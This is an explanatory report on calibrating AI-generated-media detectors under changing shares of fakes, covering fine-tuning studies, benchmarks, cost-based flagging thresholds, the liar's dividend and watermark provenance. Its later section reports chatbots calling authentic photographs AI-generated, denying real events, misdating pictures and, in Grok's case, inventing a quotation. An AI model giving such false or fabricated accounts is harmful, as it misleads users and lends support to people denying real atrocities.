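Training a model to give probabilities can also help on one task and hurt on another. Iqbal and colleagues compared Nimble-9B, which was trained to choose between options, with its base model. Nimble-9B was better calibrated at recognising what customers wanted, but on financial sentiment it was worse calibrated and scored 12 points lower on a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally.

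### Training on stated shares and dated examples

For a chatbot, the prevalence input would be a sentence in the prompt. Most of the post-trained models that Laubrock tested overreacted to such a sentence. A developer could train against this by varying the share of fakes, stating the true share in many wordings and applying log loss to the verdict. Reacting too strongly or too weakly to the stated share would then raise the loss. This training method appears to be untested for both text and images.

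Developers could also attach a date to each training example. A model trained on dated clips with verified origins might learn that fakes have become more common, and that a storm clip posted in 2019 is less likely to be synthetic than one posted in 2026. For that to work, the share of fakes in each period's examples would have to match the actual share at the time. Using equal numbers of real and fake clips for every year would teach the model that the date is irrelevant. Taking examples from fact-checks would also misstate the share, because fact-checkers mostly see disputed items.

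Dated examples also stop at the training cutoff, so the model would have to extrapolate from there.

### Laubrock's training study

Fine-tuning a model on a few authenticity judgments can greatly change its answers, but the change may not carry over to other material. Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 judgments of whether a German news text was written by a human or an AI. The human texts came from an Austrian newspaper, and two open models wrote the AI texts.

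One version had correct labels and another had random ones. In a third, the labels followed a stereotype, calling the more formal texts "AI" whoever had written them. A fourth answered an unrelated question about each text's topic. The table gives d′, averaged over three training runs:

| Texts judged | No added judgments | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
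| Other texts from the same news collection | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels improved the model's detection of AI text well beyond the training texts. A d′ of 2.18 means that a randomly chosen AI-written newspaper text scores as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human-written one about 94% of the time. For textbook summaries the figure is about 84%. The local newspaper's AI texts came from GPT-5.4, which had written none of the training texts, so the model had learned more than how to recognise the two generators used in training. Training on random labels or on the topic question had no such effect, so practice with the format cannot explain the improvement.

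On chat messages, the same training made the judgments worse than guessing. An AI-written message scored as more AI-like than a human one only about 34% of the time. Laubrock traced this to the texts, because simple word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news also tended to score human chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Some features that mark AI writing in news must therefore mark human writing in chats.

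The fine-tuned model still contained the information it needed to tell AI chats from human ones. A simple classifier trained on its internal activations separated them with a d′ of about 1.3, nearly as well as before fine-tuning. The training had changed which features the model's answers relied on. Across the 300 chats, its answers had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a classifier that had learned AI authorship from news, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels.

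A model trained on a narrow set can therefore learn a rule that works almost perfectly on similar items but gives reversed answers on other kinds. Testing only on other news texts would not have revealed the failure on chats. A developer who fine-tunes a model on news photographs should likewise test it on kinds of images absent from the training data, such as screenshots or illustrations, although nobody appears to have shown such a reversal for images.

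Updating the prior would not help with the chats, because it adds the same constant to every score and so leaves the chats in the wrong order. Ordinary post-training may not help either. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune the official OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text was written by an AI.

### What pretraining contributes

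Some models can tell real images from generated ones without being trained to. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* tests this with two captions, "an AI-generated image" and "a real image". A vision-language encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists gives a direction. An image's score is how far it lies along that direction.

This plain pair of captions reached an average AUROC of 95.7% across 24 test sets with PE-Core, a recent encoder, and 93.5% with another, MoE-ViE. The best of 11 trained detectors reached 94.0%. With an older CLIP model, the captions reached 55.7%, close to guessing.

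The researchers suggest that greater exposure to AI-generated images during pretraining may explain the result, but testing this would require training the same encoder with and without such images. Either way, the result concerns how well encoders tell real images from fake ones, and it does not show that the newer encoders have learned how common fakes are.

The captions pick up some associations that act like a prior. With MoE-ViE, real paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations more AI-like than real photographs. This could be because AI images in the pretraining data include more paintings and illustrations. If so, an operator who added a higher prior for illustrations would count their frequency twice. The full method reduces the problem by comparing captions within each type of image, such as captions for an AI-generated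 painting and a painting by a human artist. Together with other corrections, this raises the average AUC to 96.8% for PE-Core and 98.2% for MoE-ViE.

### Which methods have been tried on synthetic media

Only the caption pair and fine-tuning on authenticity judgments have direct results on synthetic media, and those results are about discrimination. The case for a replaceable prior rests on Bayes' rule and on experiments in other fields:

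| Method | Results on synthetic media | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training, then a new prior | Balanced detectors are common, but no test of the new prior found | Medical, biological and financial data |
| Logit adjustment during training | None found | Ordinary photographs |
| Prevalence or prior as an input | None found | Simulated statistical problems, temperatures |
| Scoring-rule rewards | None found | Other decision tasks |
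| Training on stated shares or dated examples | None found | None found |
| Fine-tuning on authenticity judgments | German text | |
| Caption pair | Images | |

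## Testing calibration across different shares of fakes

Whichever method sets a model's prior, evaluators need to check that the model's probabilities are right and stay right when the share of fakes changes. Most published tests can't show this because they use a single test set, often half real and half fake.

### What a flag means at different shares

The share of flags that are correct depends on the prevalence π as well as on the detector:

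share of flags that are correct = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Among the items the detector passes, the synthetic share is

π × (1 − TPR) ÷ [π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)]

With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the results are:

| Prevalence | Flags that are correct | Passed items that are synthetic | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% | 92.5% |
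| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 92.5% |

When 2% of clips are fake, nearly three in four flags are wrong, but only about one in 470 of the clips that pass is fake. When 30% are fake, most flags are right, but about one in 23 of the clips that pass is fake.

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the share of fakes, because it weights fakes and authentic items equally. AUROC doesn't depend on that share either. Both are useful for comparing how well detectors tell fakes from authentic items, but neither measures how likely a flagged item is to be fake. Jia and colleagues call accuracy on a balanced test "a poor deployment guide".

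Chrysidis and colleagues built a benchmark of images from X. On their test set, which was half AI-generated, GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the authentic ones, so 79% of its flags were correct. In the full collection, AI images make up only about 21% of the AI-generated and miscaptioned images combined. At that share and the same error rates, only about half of its flags would be correct.

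### A detector that is calibrated at one share

Suppose a detector gives only five different probabilities, and a tester runs it on 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 authentic clips. The last three columns show how many of the clips with each probability are really synthetic, at three different prevalences:

| Stated probability | Synthetic clips | Authentic clips | At 50% | At 30% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
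| 5% | 30 | 570 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 80% | 63% | 8% |
| 95% | 570 | 30 | 95% | 89% | 28% |

A reliability diagram plots the actual share of synthetic clips against the stated probability, so a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. This detector is perfectly calibrated on the balanced test. When 2% of clips are synthetic, all its points fall below the diagonal, and only 28% of the clips it rates 95% likely to be synthetic really are.

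The detector's average log loss doesn't reveal the problem, because its errors on fakes mirror its errors on authentic clips, which keeps the average at 0.348 at every prevalence. But at a prevalence of 2%, someone who always answered "2%" would have a much better log loss of 0.098. A log loss therefore means little until the tester compares it with the log loss from giving the same answer every time.

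### The prevalence sweep

A tester can simulate different synthetic shares by reweighting one labelled test set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives the weights. If the set's synthetic share is π₀ and the tester wants to simulate a share of π, each synthetic item counts π ÷ π₀ times and each authentic item counts (1 − π) ÷ (1 − π₀) times. To simulate a 2% share with a balanced set, the weights are 0.04 for synthetic items and 1.96 for authentic ones.

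The full test then has five steps:

1. Set aside labelled items that nobody used to train or calibrate the model.
2. Choose prevalences that cover the plausible range, such as 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and calculate the weights for each.
3. At each prevalence, prepare three versions of the model's probabilities: uncorrected, corrected with the true share, and corrected with an estimated share. The estimate has to come from the model's outputs on a batch with that share, without using the batch's labels.
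4. For each version, draw a reliability diagram and calculate the weighted log loss and Brier score.
5. Compare these with the scores for always answering with the true share.

For the five-score detector, the log losses are as follows. The estimated shares are made up, with errors of a plausible size:

| True share | Uncorrected | Corrected with the true share | Corrected with an estimate | Same answer for every clip |
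|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.348 | 0.064 | 0.070 (estimate 4.3%) | 0.098 |
| 30% | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.326 (estimate 20%) | 0.611 |
| 50% | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.357 (estimate 40%) | 0.693 |

The gap between the first two versions measures the error from a wrong prior, and the gap between the second and third measures the error from estimating the share badly. When the true share of fakes is 2%, correcting with an estimate more than twice that still removes almost all of the error from the wrong prior. If the reliability curve is off the diagonal even after correction with the true share, the model's likelihood ratios are wrong.

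The Brier score shows the same pattern less clearly when fakes are rare. At 2% fakes, it is 0.016 with the right correction and 0.020 for the constant answer. The gap is small because squaring small probabilities makes them tiny. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between the two scores in terms of decision thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0% to 100% equally, while log loss gives more weight to thresholds near the two ends. The paper also derives versions of both scores that cover only a chosen range, such as 5% to 20%, for operators who know roughly which thresholds they would use.

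An operator who is unsure of the prevalence, or share of fakes, can average accuracy over a range of plausible values. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds, because plausible shares can differ by orders of magnitude. For a range of 2% to 30%, this puts half the weight on shares below about 8.6%. The paper also shows that AUROC can be read as an average of accuracy over many prevalences, but the model's own scores determine how much each prevalence counts. Comparing two models by AUROC therefore weights the prevalences differently for each model.

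Reweighting works for a detector because its score for a clip doesn't depend on the other clips. If a general-purpose model's prompt states the share of fakes, or includes examples that imply it, the tester has to run the model again with a new prompt for each share. Reweighting its old answers would show only how it behaves with the old prompt.

### A fault in binned calibration errors

Testers often reduce a reliability diagram to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual shares. To calculate it, they commonly sort the items by score and split the list into bins of equal size. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that this method can indicate large errors where none exist.

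The problem arises when many items have the same score. Suppose a model gives every item 50% on a balanced test. These scores are uninformative but calibrated. If the data file lists all the authentic items first, sorting by score leaves them in that order, and each bin contains only authentic items or only fakes. The calculated error is then 50 percentage points, although the true error is zero. Biswas had to withdraw two findings from an earlier version of the work because of this fault.

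Chatbots that answer in round numbers, such as 80% or 90%, would produce many ties. Keeping tied items in one bin avoids the problem. Log loss and the Brier score don't need bins.

### What medical researchers found

Medical researchers have studied changing prevalence for longer, because a disease can be common in a specialist clinic and rare in a screening programme. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained neural networks for 30 tasks, including classifying X-rays, microscope images and endoscopy pictures. They tested the networks on data in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

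Calibration generally got worse as the class shares moved away from the balanced shares of the development set. Temperature scaling, which only stretches or shrinks the scores, could not fix this. The calibration error stayed close to zero when Godau and colleagues also fitted an offset for each class and weighted the calibration data by the expected prevalences. This worked even when they deliberately made those prevalences slightly wrong, which is consistent with the example above, where a poor estimate made little difference.

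Recalibration reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by an average of 25% on the 24 two-class tasks. A threshold tuned on development data did not carry over to other prevalences. Accuracy did not carry over either, and differed between development and deployment data by up to 18 percentage points without recalibration and up to 41 with it. The larger figure presumably comes from networks that distinguish the classes poorly, since at a ratio of ten to one, a network can be right 91% of the time by always predicting the common class.

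The study by Godau and colleagues has two limits that matter for synthetic media. The most extreme ratio they tested was ten to one, a prevalence of about 9%, so they did not test shares as low as 2%. They changed the prevalence by resampling the same images, which kept the appearance of each class fixed.

A model with a good AUROC can also be poorly calibrated for part of the population. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* gives an example from American intensive care, using a standard score that predicts deaths in hospital. The score's AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for the former and almost perfectly calibrated for the latter. The sample was too small to generalise from. A tester of media models could similarly compare AUROC and calibration on dramatic and mundane footage.

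These methods remain uncommon. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 studies using the same medical datasets mentioned recalibration. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, two on machine learning or its social effects and one on health. Fewer than 15% of the papers reported a Brier score, and fewer than 5% reported log loss.

### Changing the date as well as the share

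A prevalence sweep simulates pure label shift, because the weights change how much each item counts but not what the items look like. To test for class-conditional shift as well, the tester needs fakes from generators released after the model's training data ends and authentic footage from the same period. The tester can then vary the share of fakes by changing the weights, and vary the period by swapping the items.

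If a test combines new fakes with old authentic clips, a model can tell them apart by clues to their age. Such a test would also miss false alarms on current footage.

Chrysidis and colleagues come closest to this design, because they matched authentic and AI-generated images by year. The table takes Gemma 3's true-positive rates for early 2023 (82%) and late 2025 (62%), with its overall false-positive rate of 31%, and applies them to two prevalences:

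| | Images from early 2023 | Images from late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% synthetic | 5% of flags correct, 0.5% of passed images synthetic | 4% of flags correct, 1.1% of passed images synthetic |
| 30% synthetic | 53% of flags correct, 10% of passed images synthetic | 46% of flags correct, 19% of passed images synthetic |

The rise in prevalence makes flags about ten times as likely to be correct. Newer fakes have only a small effect on how often flags are correct, but they roughly double the share of fakes among the images that pass. An operator who looked only at flagged images would notice the effect of the rise in prevalence but miss most of the effect of newer fakes.

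The authentic images in this benchmark all came from posts flagged as misleading in a Community Note, so they may not represent ordinary photographs. The test recorded only verdicts, not probabilities, for the general-purpose models, so its results can't be used to make reliability diagrams for them. No published test of calibration on images or video appears to vary both the share of fakes and the date.

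Biswas tested calibration across generators, using three detectors trained to recognise face swaps. Biswas hypothesised that calibration would be worse for newer generators, but it was not after accounting for how well the detector could recognise each generator's fakes. A correction fitted on familiar fakes failed most on the generators where AUROC was lowest, with a correlation of −0.98 between AUROC and calibration error. A generator's release date therefore matters mainly because detectors tend to recognise newer fakes less well, so testers should report results by generator as well as by year.

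When Biswas refitted the correction with labels from the new generator, the calibration error fell to between 0.008 and 0.06 in all 61 tests. Some of the detectors tested were no better than guessing. A detector with no useful evidence can be calibrated by giving every item roughly the same probability, so a low calibration error is of little use without a measure of how well the detector separates real items from fakes.

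### Dated and rolling benchmarks

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of detectors on media in circulation. It used 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly AI-manipulated in 2024, either on social media or through the verification site TrueMedia.org. The AUROC of open-source detectors was 45% lower for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human analysts.

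Those results showed that the older benchmarks were out of date, but not how much of the fall came from newer generators. The authentic items also differed, because people often submitted media that they had trouble classifying. Chandra and colleagues also removed images and videos without photorealistic faces, which would have excluded most clips like the one of the wave hitting the ship. The collection is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

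Later benchmarks use release dates more systematically. *AI-GenBench* (2025) puts 36 image generators in historical order, trains each detector on the older ones and tests it on those released next. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) explains why this is more realistic than testing on any generator left out of training. Recognising an unfamiliar generator from 2021 doesn't show that a detector trained on 2024 fakes can handle next year's generators.

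Gushchin and colleagues group generators by release year but, as a control, keep five in the training, validation and test data. If a detector does badly on unfamiliar generators but well on those five in the same test set, the likely cause is that the fakes are new. If it does badly on both, the cause may be something else, such as image quality.

Some detectors decline more than others on newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tests five detectors, all trained on the same data, on images from 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. DINO-MAC's average AUROC was 91.5% on all 33 generators and 85.6% on the 14 newer ones. SPAI's was 82.2% on all 33 and 82.5% on the newer ones. The study's own detector, FOX, averaged 96.1% and 93.4%.

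*EA-Swin* (2026) reports that video benchmarks often become outdated within months because the flaws of older generators are easy to detect. One response is a rolling benchmark, to which the organisers keep adding new generators. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. It began with 250 images from each of 43 generators and ten videos from each of 27, a set small enough to keep current and to discourage people from training on it. Microsoft lists the benchmark's latest update as spring 2026 and tries to document each generator's release date.

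That benchmark contains almost no authentic media, so it can't measure a false-positive rate. It also has only ten videos per generator, so a detector that catches all ten could still have a true-positive rate as low as 69%.

Other video benchmarks update the fakes but not the authentic footage. Ma and colleagues list release dates for 31 generators but took all their authentic videos from one existing dataset and reused the same 2,000 for each of the 11 commercial systems. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) includes Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 but also uses a single pool of authentic videos for all generators. Sharing a pool makes the generators easier to compare, because differences between authentic clips can't affect the results. But it also means these benchmarks can't show whether false alarms become more common on newer footage.

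### How many authentic items a test needs

When fakes are rare, the usefulness of a flag depends heavily on the false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 2% and a true-positive rate of 90%, 79% of flags are correct if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, 65% if it is 1% and 48% if it is 2%. Telling these rates apart takes many authentic items:

| Authentic items | Margin of error for a false-positive rate of 1% |
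|---|---|
| 300 | ±1.1 points |
| 1,500 | ±0.5 points |
| 9,500 | ±0.2 points |
| 38,000 | ±0.1 points |

Showing only that the rate is below 1% is easier. If a detector makes no false alarms on 300 authentic items, its true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a detector needs a true rate well below 1% to pass this test reliably. One with a true rate of 0.5% would make no false alarms on 300 items only 22% of the time.

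Many video benchmarks have too few authentic clips to test calibration when fakes are rare. *DF26* (2026) introduces a test with recent generators, in which people recognised only 25% of the fakes from one version of LTX 2.3. According to *VAE Rhythm* (2026), that test has 2,420 generated clips but only 271 authentic ones, and ViF-Bench has 2,995 generated clips and 165 authentic ones. If a detector wrongly flagged three of the 271 authentic clips, its true false-positive rate could be between 0.2% and 3.2%. Across that range, if 2% of videos were fake and the detector caught 90% of them, between 36% and 90% of its flags would be correct.

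Image benchmarks can be much larger. The test set that Ding and colleagues built has about 120,000 authentic images, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.06 percentage points. A tester can pool authentic items across generators, but has to measure the true-positive rate separately for each generator.

Counting files can overstate how much information a test contains. Liang and colleagues cut their 1,830 authentic crisis clips from 675 source videos. Clips from the same video share a camera, lighting and compression, so a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the others. If a detector always gave the same result for every clip from one source, the set would provide no more information than 675 independent clips. Testers should therefore calculate the margin of error by resampling whole source videos.

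Reweighting to a low prevalence also makes the results depend on a few authentic items. In the five-score example, the estimate that 28% of the top-scoring clips are synthetic at 2% prevalence depends on just 30 authentic clips. Because of sampling error in that count alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%. Adding more fakes to the test would barely narrow this range.

Labelling errors limit how low a false-positive rate a test can measure, however large the sample. When the head of Chandra and colleagues' labelling team reviewed 243 videos, they disagreed with the first reviewer about whether the video was real or fake in 2.1% of cases. If 1% of the supposedly authentic clips in a test are actually synthetic, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. To measure rates that low, testers need authentic footage with a documented origin, such as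 original camera files from a newsroom's own staff, which they can compress as a platform would.

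## Deciding what to flag when real footage can be mistaken for fake

At a prior of 30%, the ship clip is 70% likely to be fake. Even if that probability is calibrated, whether a platform should flag the clip also depends on how much harm it would do to flag real footage or to leave a fake unflagged.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Let p be the posterior, F the cost of flagging an authentic clip and M the cost of passing a fake. Flagging is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Passing has an average cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

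p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a clip is a 50% chance that it is fake. If dismissing a real clip is four times as bad as passing a fake, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and the ship clip, at 70%, falls below it. If one missed fake counts as one unit of harm, flagging the ship clip would do 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of harm on average, and passing it would do 0.7. The platform should send the clip to a human reviewer if the burden of a review is less than 0.7 units.

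If a review adds a loss of 0.2 and always finds the truth, it has the lowest expected loss for every posterior between 20% and 95%. The software should then pass clips below that range and flag only those above it. Under the old prior of 2%, the ship clip had a posterior of 10% and would have passed without review. With the updated prior, the software sends it to a reviewer instead of immediately labeling it fake. A reviewer who is wrong a tenth of the time would add only 0.19 to the expected loss of reviewing this clip.

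The harm from a mistake depends on what a flag leads to and who is deciding. Jia and colleagues note that a detector score may be enough to prioritise an item for review yet "far too weak for a public accusation". For a newsroom, broadcasting a fake may be four times as bad as holding back a real clip, in which case it should hold back anything more than 20% likely to be fake. DW's *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (2026) describes how AI-generated pictures fooled several international news organisations, including DW.

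### What a higher prior does on its own

A higher prior lowers the evidence needed to flag a clip. If the threshold for flagging is an 80% probability that the clip is fake, the required likelihood ratio is 196 at a prior of 2%, but only 9.3 at a prior of 30%. Raising the prior doesn't make the detector better at telling fakes from authentic clips, so it catches more fakes only by also flagging more authentic clips. That trade is worthwhile if fakes have become more common.

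The table shows the total cost of mistakes per 10,000 clips for a detector with a d′ of 2 whose scores follow bell curves of equal width. A missed fake costs 1 and a false flag costs 4:

| Actual prevalence | Assumed prior 2% | Assumed prior 10% | Assumed prior 30% | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 195 | 260 | 780 | 200 |
| 10% | 955 | 880 | 1,165 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 2,850 | 2,430 | 2,120 | 3,000 |

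If 10% of clips are fake, raising the assumed prior from 10% to 30% catches about 240 more fakes but wrongly flags about 130 more authentic clips. Because each false flag counts four times as much as a missed fake, the platform would do better to switch the detector off than to use the 30% prior.

### Growing suspicion on r/RealOrAI

Something similar may be happening to people who practise spotting fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures, videos and audio clips are real. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and challenges others to find it. A bot collects the answer privately and, after 12 hours, publishes a score for how strongly the comments favour "AI".

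Elmas found 285 challenge posts with both a score and a confirmed answer, posted between May 2025 and April 2026. The community was right about 72.3% of them, while always answering "real" would have been right 58% of the time. It called 55 of the 166 real posts AI (33%) and missed 24 of the 119 AI posts (20%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.2. The community behaved as if 56% of the posts were AI-generated, when the actual share was 42%.

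This lean grew during the year. The odds that the community would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007). Its odds of recognising an AI post rose by about 14% a month, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study found no significant decline in accuracy (p = 0.22), because the two trends roughly cancelled out, although its introduction says that accuracy declined.

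This pattern would appear if forum members came to expect more fakes without getting better or worse at telling fake from real, and Elmas suggests that their expectations have risen as AI media became more common. But Elmas also points out that better generators, changing forum norms or a different mix of posts could explain the rise in false alarms.

The forum's figures are weak evidence about ordinary media because submitters choose items they expect to be hard, and only 37% of the challenge posts have a confirmed answer. Members may have correctly learned that fakes are more common elsewhere online, then applied that expectation to a forum with a different mix of real and fake media.

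### The liar's dividend

When people expect fakes, someone caught on a genuine recording can gain by calling it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a posterior, so a denial becomes more credible when people believe fabrication is more common. With no other evidence about whether a recording is real, a viewer who thinks 2% of such recordings are fake will give the denial a 2% chance of being true, while a viewer who thinks 30% are fake will give it a 30% chance.

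*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 American adults read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story or video fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Other participants saw no response.

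When participants had read about the scandal, both statements raised support for the politician, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even people who favoured the other party became more supportive.

Denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a significant gain (0.14 standard deviations), in November 2022, for the denial that blamed opponents. The video tests are the only ones that concern synthetic media directly, because in the text versions the politician disputed a news report.

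The evidence on belief is mixed. In the fifth experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a denial. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no clear effect on belief. Some of the extra support may come from something other than doubt, such as approval of a politician who fights back. Schiff and colleagues also found that claiming misinformation did better than apologising but not significantly better than a plain denial, so a politician may gain little by calling a true story fake instead of simply denying it.

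The video results are four years old, and viewers' priors have probably changed since then. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the November 2022 experiment. If denials become more credible as people expect more fakes, denials may work better against video today, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

In recent cases, people on opposing sides have dismissed real evidence as fake. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, most of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that some Iranian opposition accounts immediately called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it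 was authentic. The article adds that the Iranian state has itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

In July, US President Donald Trump suggested that AI might have created images documenting the Minab school attack, according to the OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026). Zhang writes in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (2026) that US responsibility for the attack is widely acknowledged, including in internal Pentagon investigations.

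### Chatbots that denied real footage and real events

A chatbot can make such a denial more convincing by appearing to confirm it independently. Grok called a real photograph of the Glasgow fire AI-generated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same with real footage of a market fire. A high prior that media is synthetic does the most harm with dramatic, authentic images like these.

Other chatbots have denied events that happened after their training data ended. When Wired tested ChatGPT and Perplexity, both denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, and Perplexity suggested that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation. Wired called such errors expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it tested.

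Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) disputes that explanation. Two days after the capture, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly by searching the web, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. The article therefore attributes the earlier error to the system that decides when to search. Both explanations can be true, because old training data does harm mainly when the chatbot doesn't search for newer information.

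Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. If surprising questions tend to trigger such flags, chatbots will rely on old data most often when the news is most surprising.

An answer that corrects one error can introduce another. Full Fact asked Grok whether Britain's prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered no but attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok left out the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

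Chatbots have also discredited authentic pictures by assigning them to the wrong time or place:

- According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok identified the photograph of the Minab graves as a picture of a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers confirmed the real location with satellite images.
- Grok said that photographs of a malnourished child in Gaza, taken in July 2025, showed Yemen in 2016, as AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* documents.
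- In June 2025, ChatGPT dated new photographs of troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles to the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles*. PolitiFact found that Grok had made the same mistake and confirmed that the photographs were current.

A better prior would not have prevented these last three errors, or the false location for the Glasgow fire. The harm was similar to what a false "AI" verdict causes, because people who wanted to dismiss the pictures could cite the chatbot. None of these cases shows how often such errors happen, because fact-checkers write about the failures they notice.

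### When to abstain

A chatbot asked about an event after its cutoff could say that its training data is too old to settle the matter, then search. If the search finds nothing, it could leave the question open. In the cost calculation, this is equivalent to sending the clip to a reviewer, except that the user must do the review.

Inconsistent answers are another reason to abstain. In June 2025, hundreds of X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. Michigan Public reports that Grok's answers sometimes changed within minutes, from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". Each user might see only one confident answer. Asking the model several times in separate conversations would reveal the disagreement, although a model can also be consistently wrong.

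Tests can discourage abstention. NewsGuard counted refusals as failures when it tested chatbots on fake videos, so a developer who trained a model to do well on that test would teach it to guess. A better test would score an abstention above a wrong answer but below a right one.

### Provenance and independent footage

With an 80% threshold, a prior of 2% and a prior of 30% lead to different decisions only for clips with a likelihood ratio between 9.3 and 196. Information about where a clip came from can move it out of that range.

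An invisible watermark left by an AI generator is one such piece of evidence. Suppose half of all fakes carry a watermark that a checking tool can read, and the watermark survives sharing 90% of the time. The tool would then find it in 45% of fakes. If it wrongly finds one in 0.01% of authentic clips, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 4,500, so a clip in which the tool finds a watermark is about 99% likely to be fake even at a prior of 2%.

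Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. Under the same assumptions, it would lower the probability that the ship clip is fake only from 70% to 56%. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* describes a Gemini app feature that checks uploaded videos for the company's SynthID watermark, but the feature can identify only content made or edited with Google's AI. A missing platform label is also weak evidence that a clip is real, because platforms leave most deepfakes unlabelled.

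Cameras can also sign authentic recordings cryptographically, which protects them from false claims that they are fake. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, once most authentic recordings are signed, a missing signature becomes a reason for suspicion. If 30% of recordings are fake and nobody signs anything, an unsigned recording has a 30% chance of being fake. If 90% of authentic recordings are signed and no fakes are, that chance rises to 81%. A witness whose old phone can't sign recordings would then struggle to be believed, and a judge that still used 30% for unsigned recordings would have a stale prior even though the overall share of fakes had not changed.

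Asking for the original file can also remove false suspicion caused by poor image quality. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed 333 US adults a two-minute educational video, either as recorded or with a ghostly second image laid over it. Viewers found the distorted version less credible. The experiment measured credibility in general, so it is only indirect evidence that viewers would mistake a badly compressed war video for a fake.

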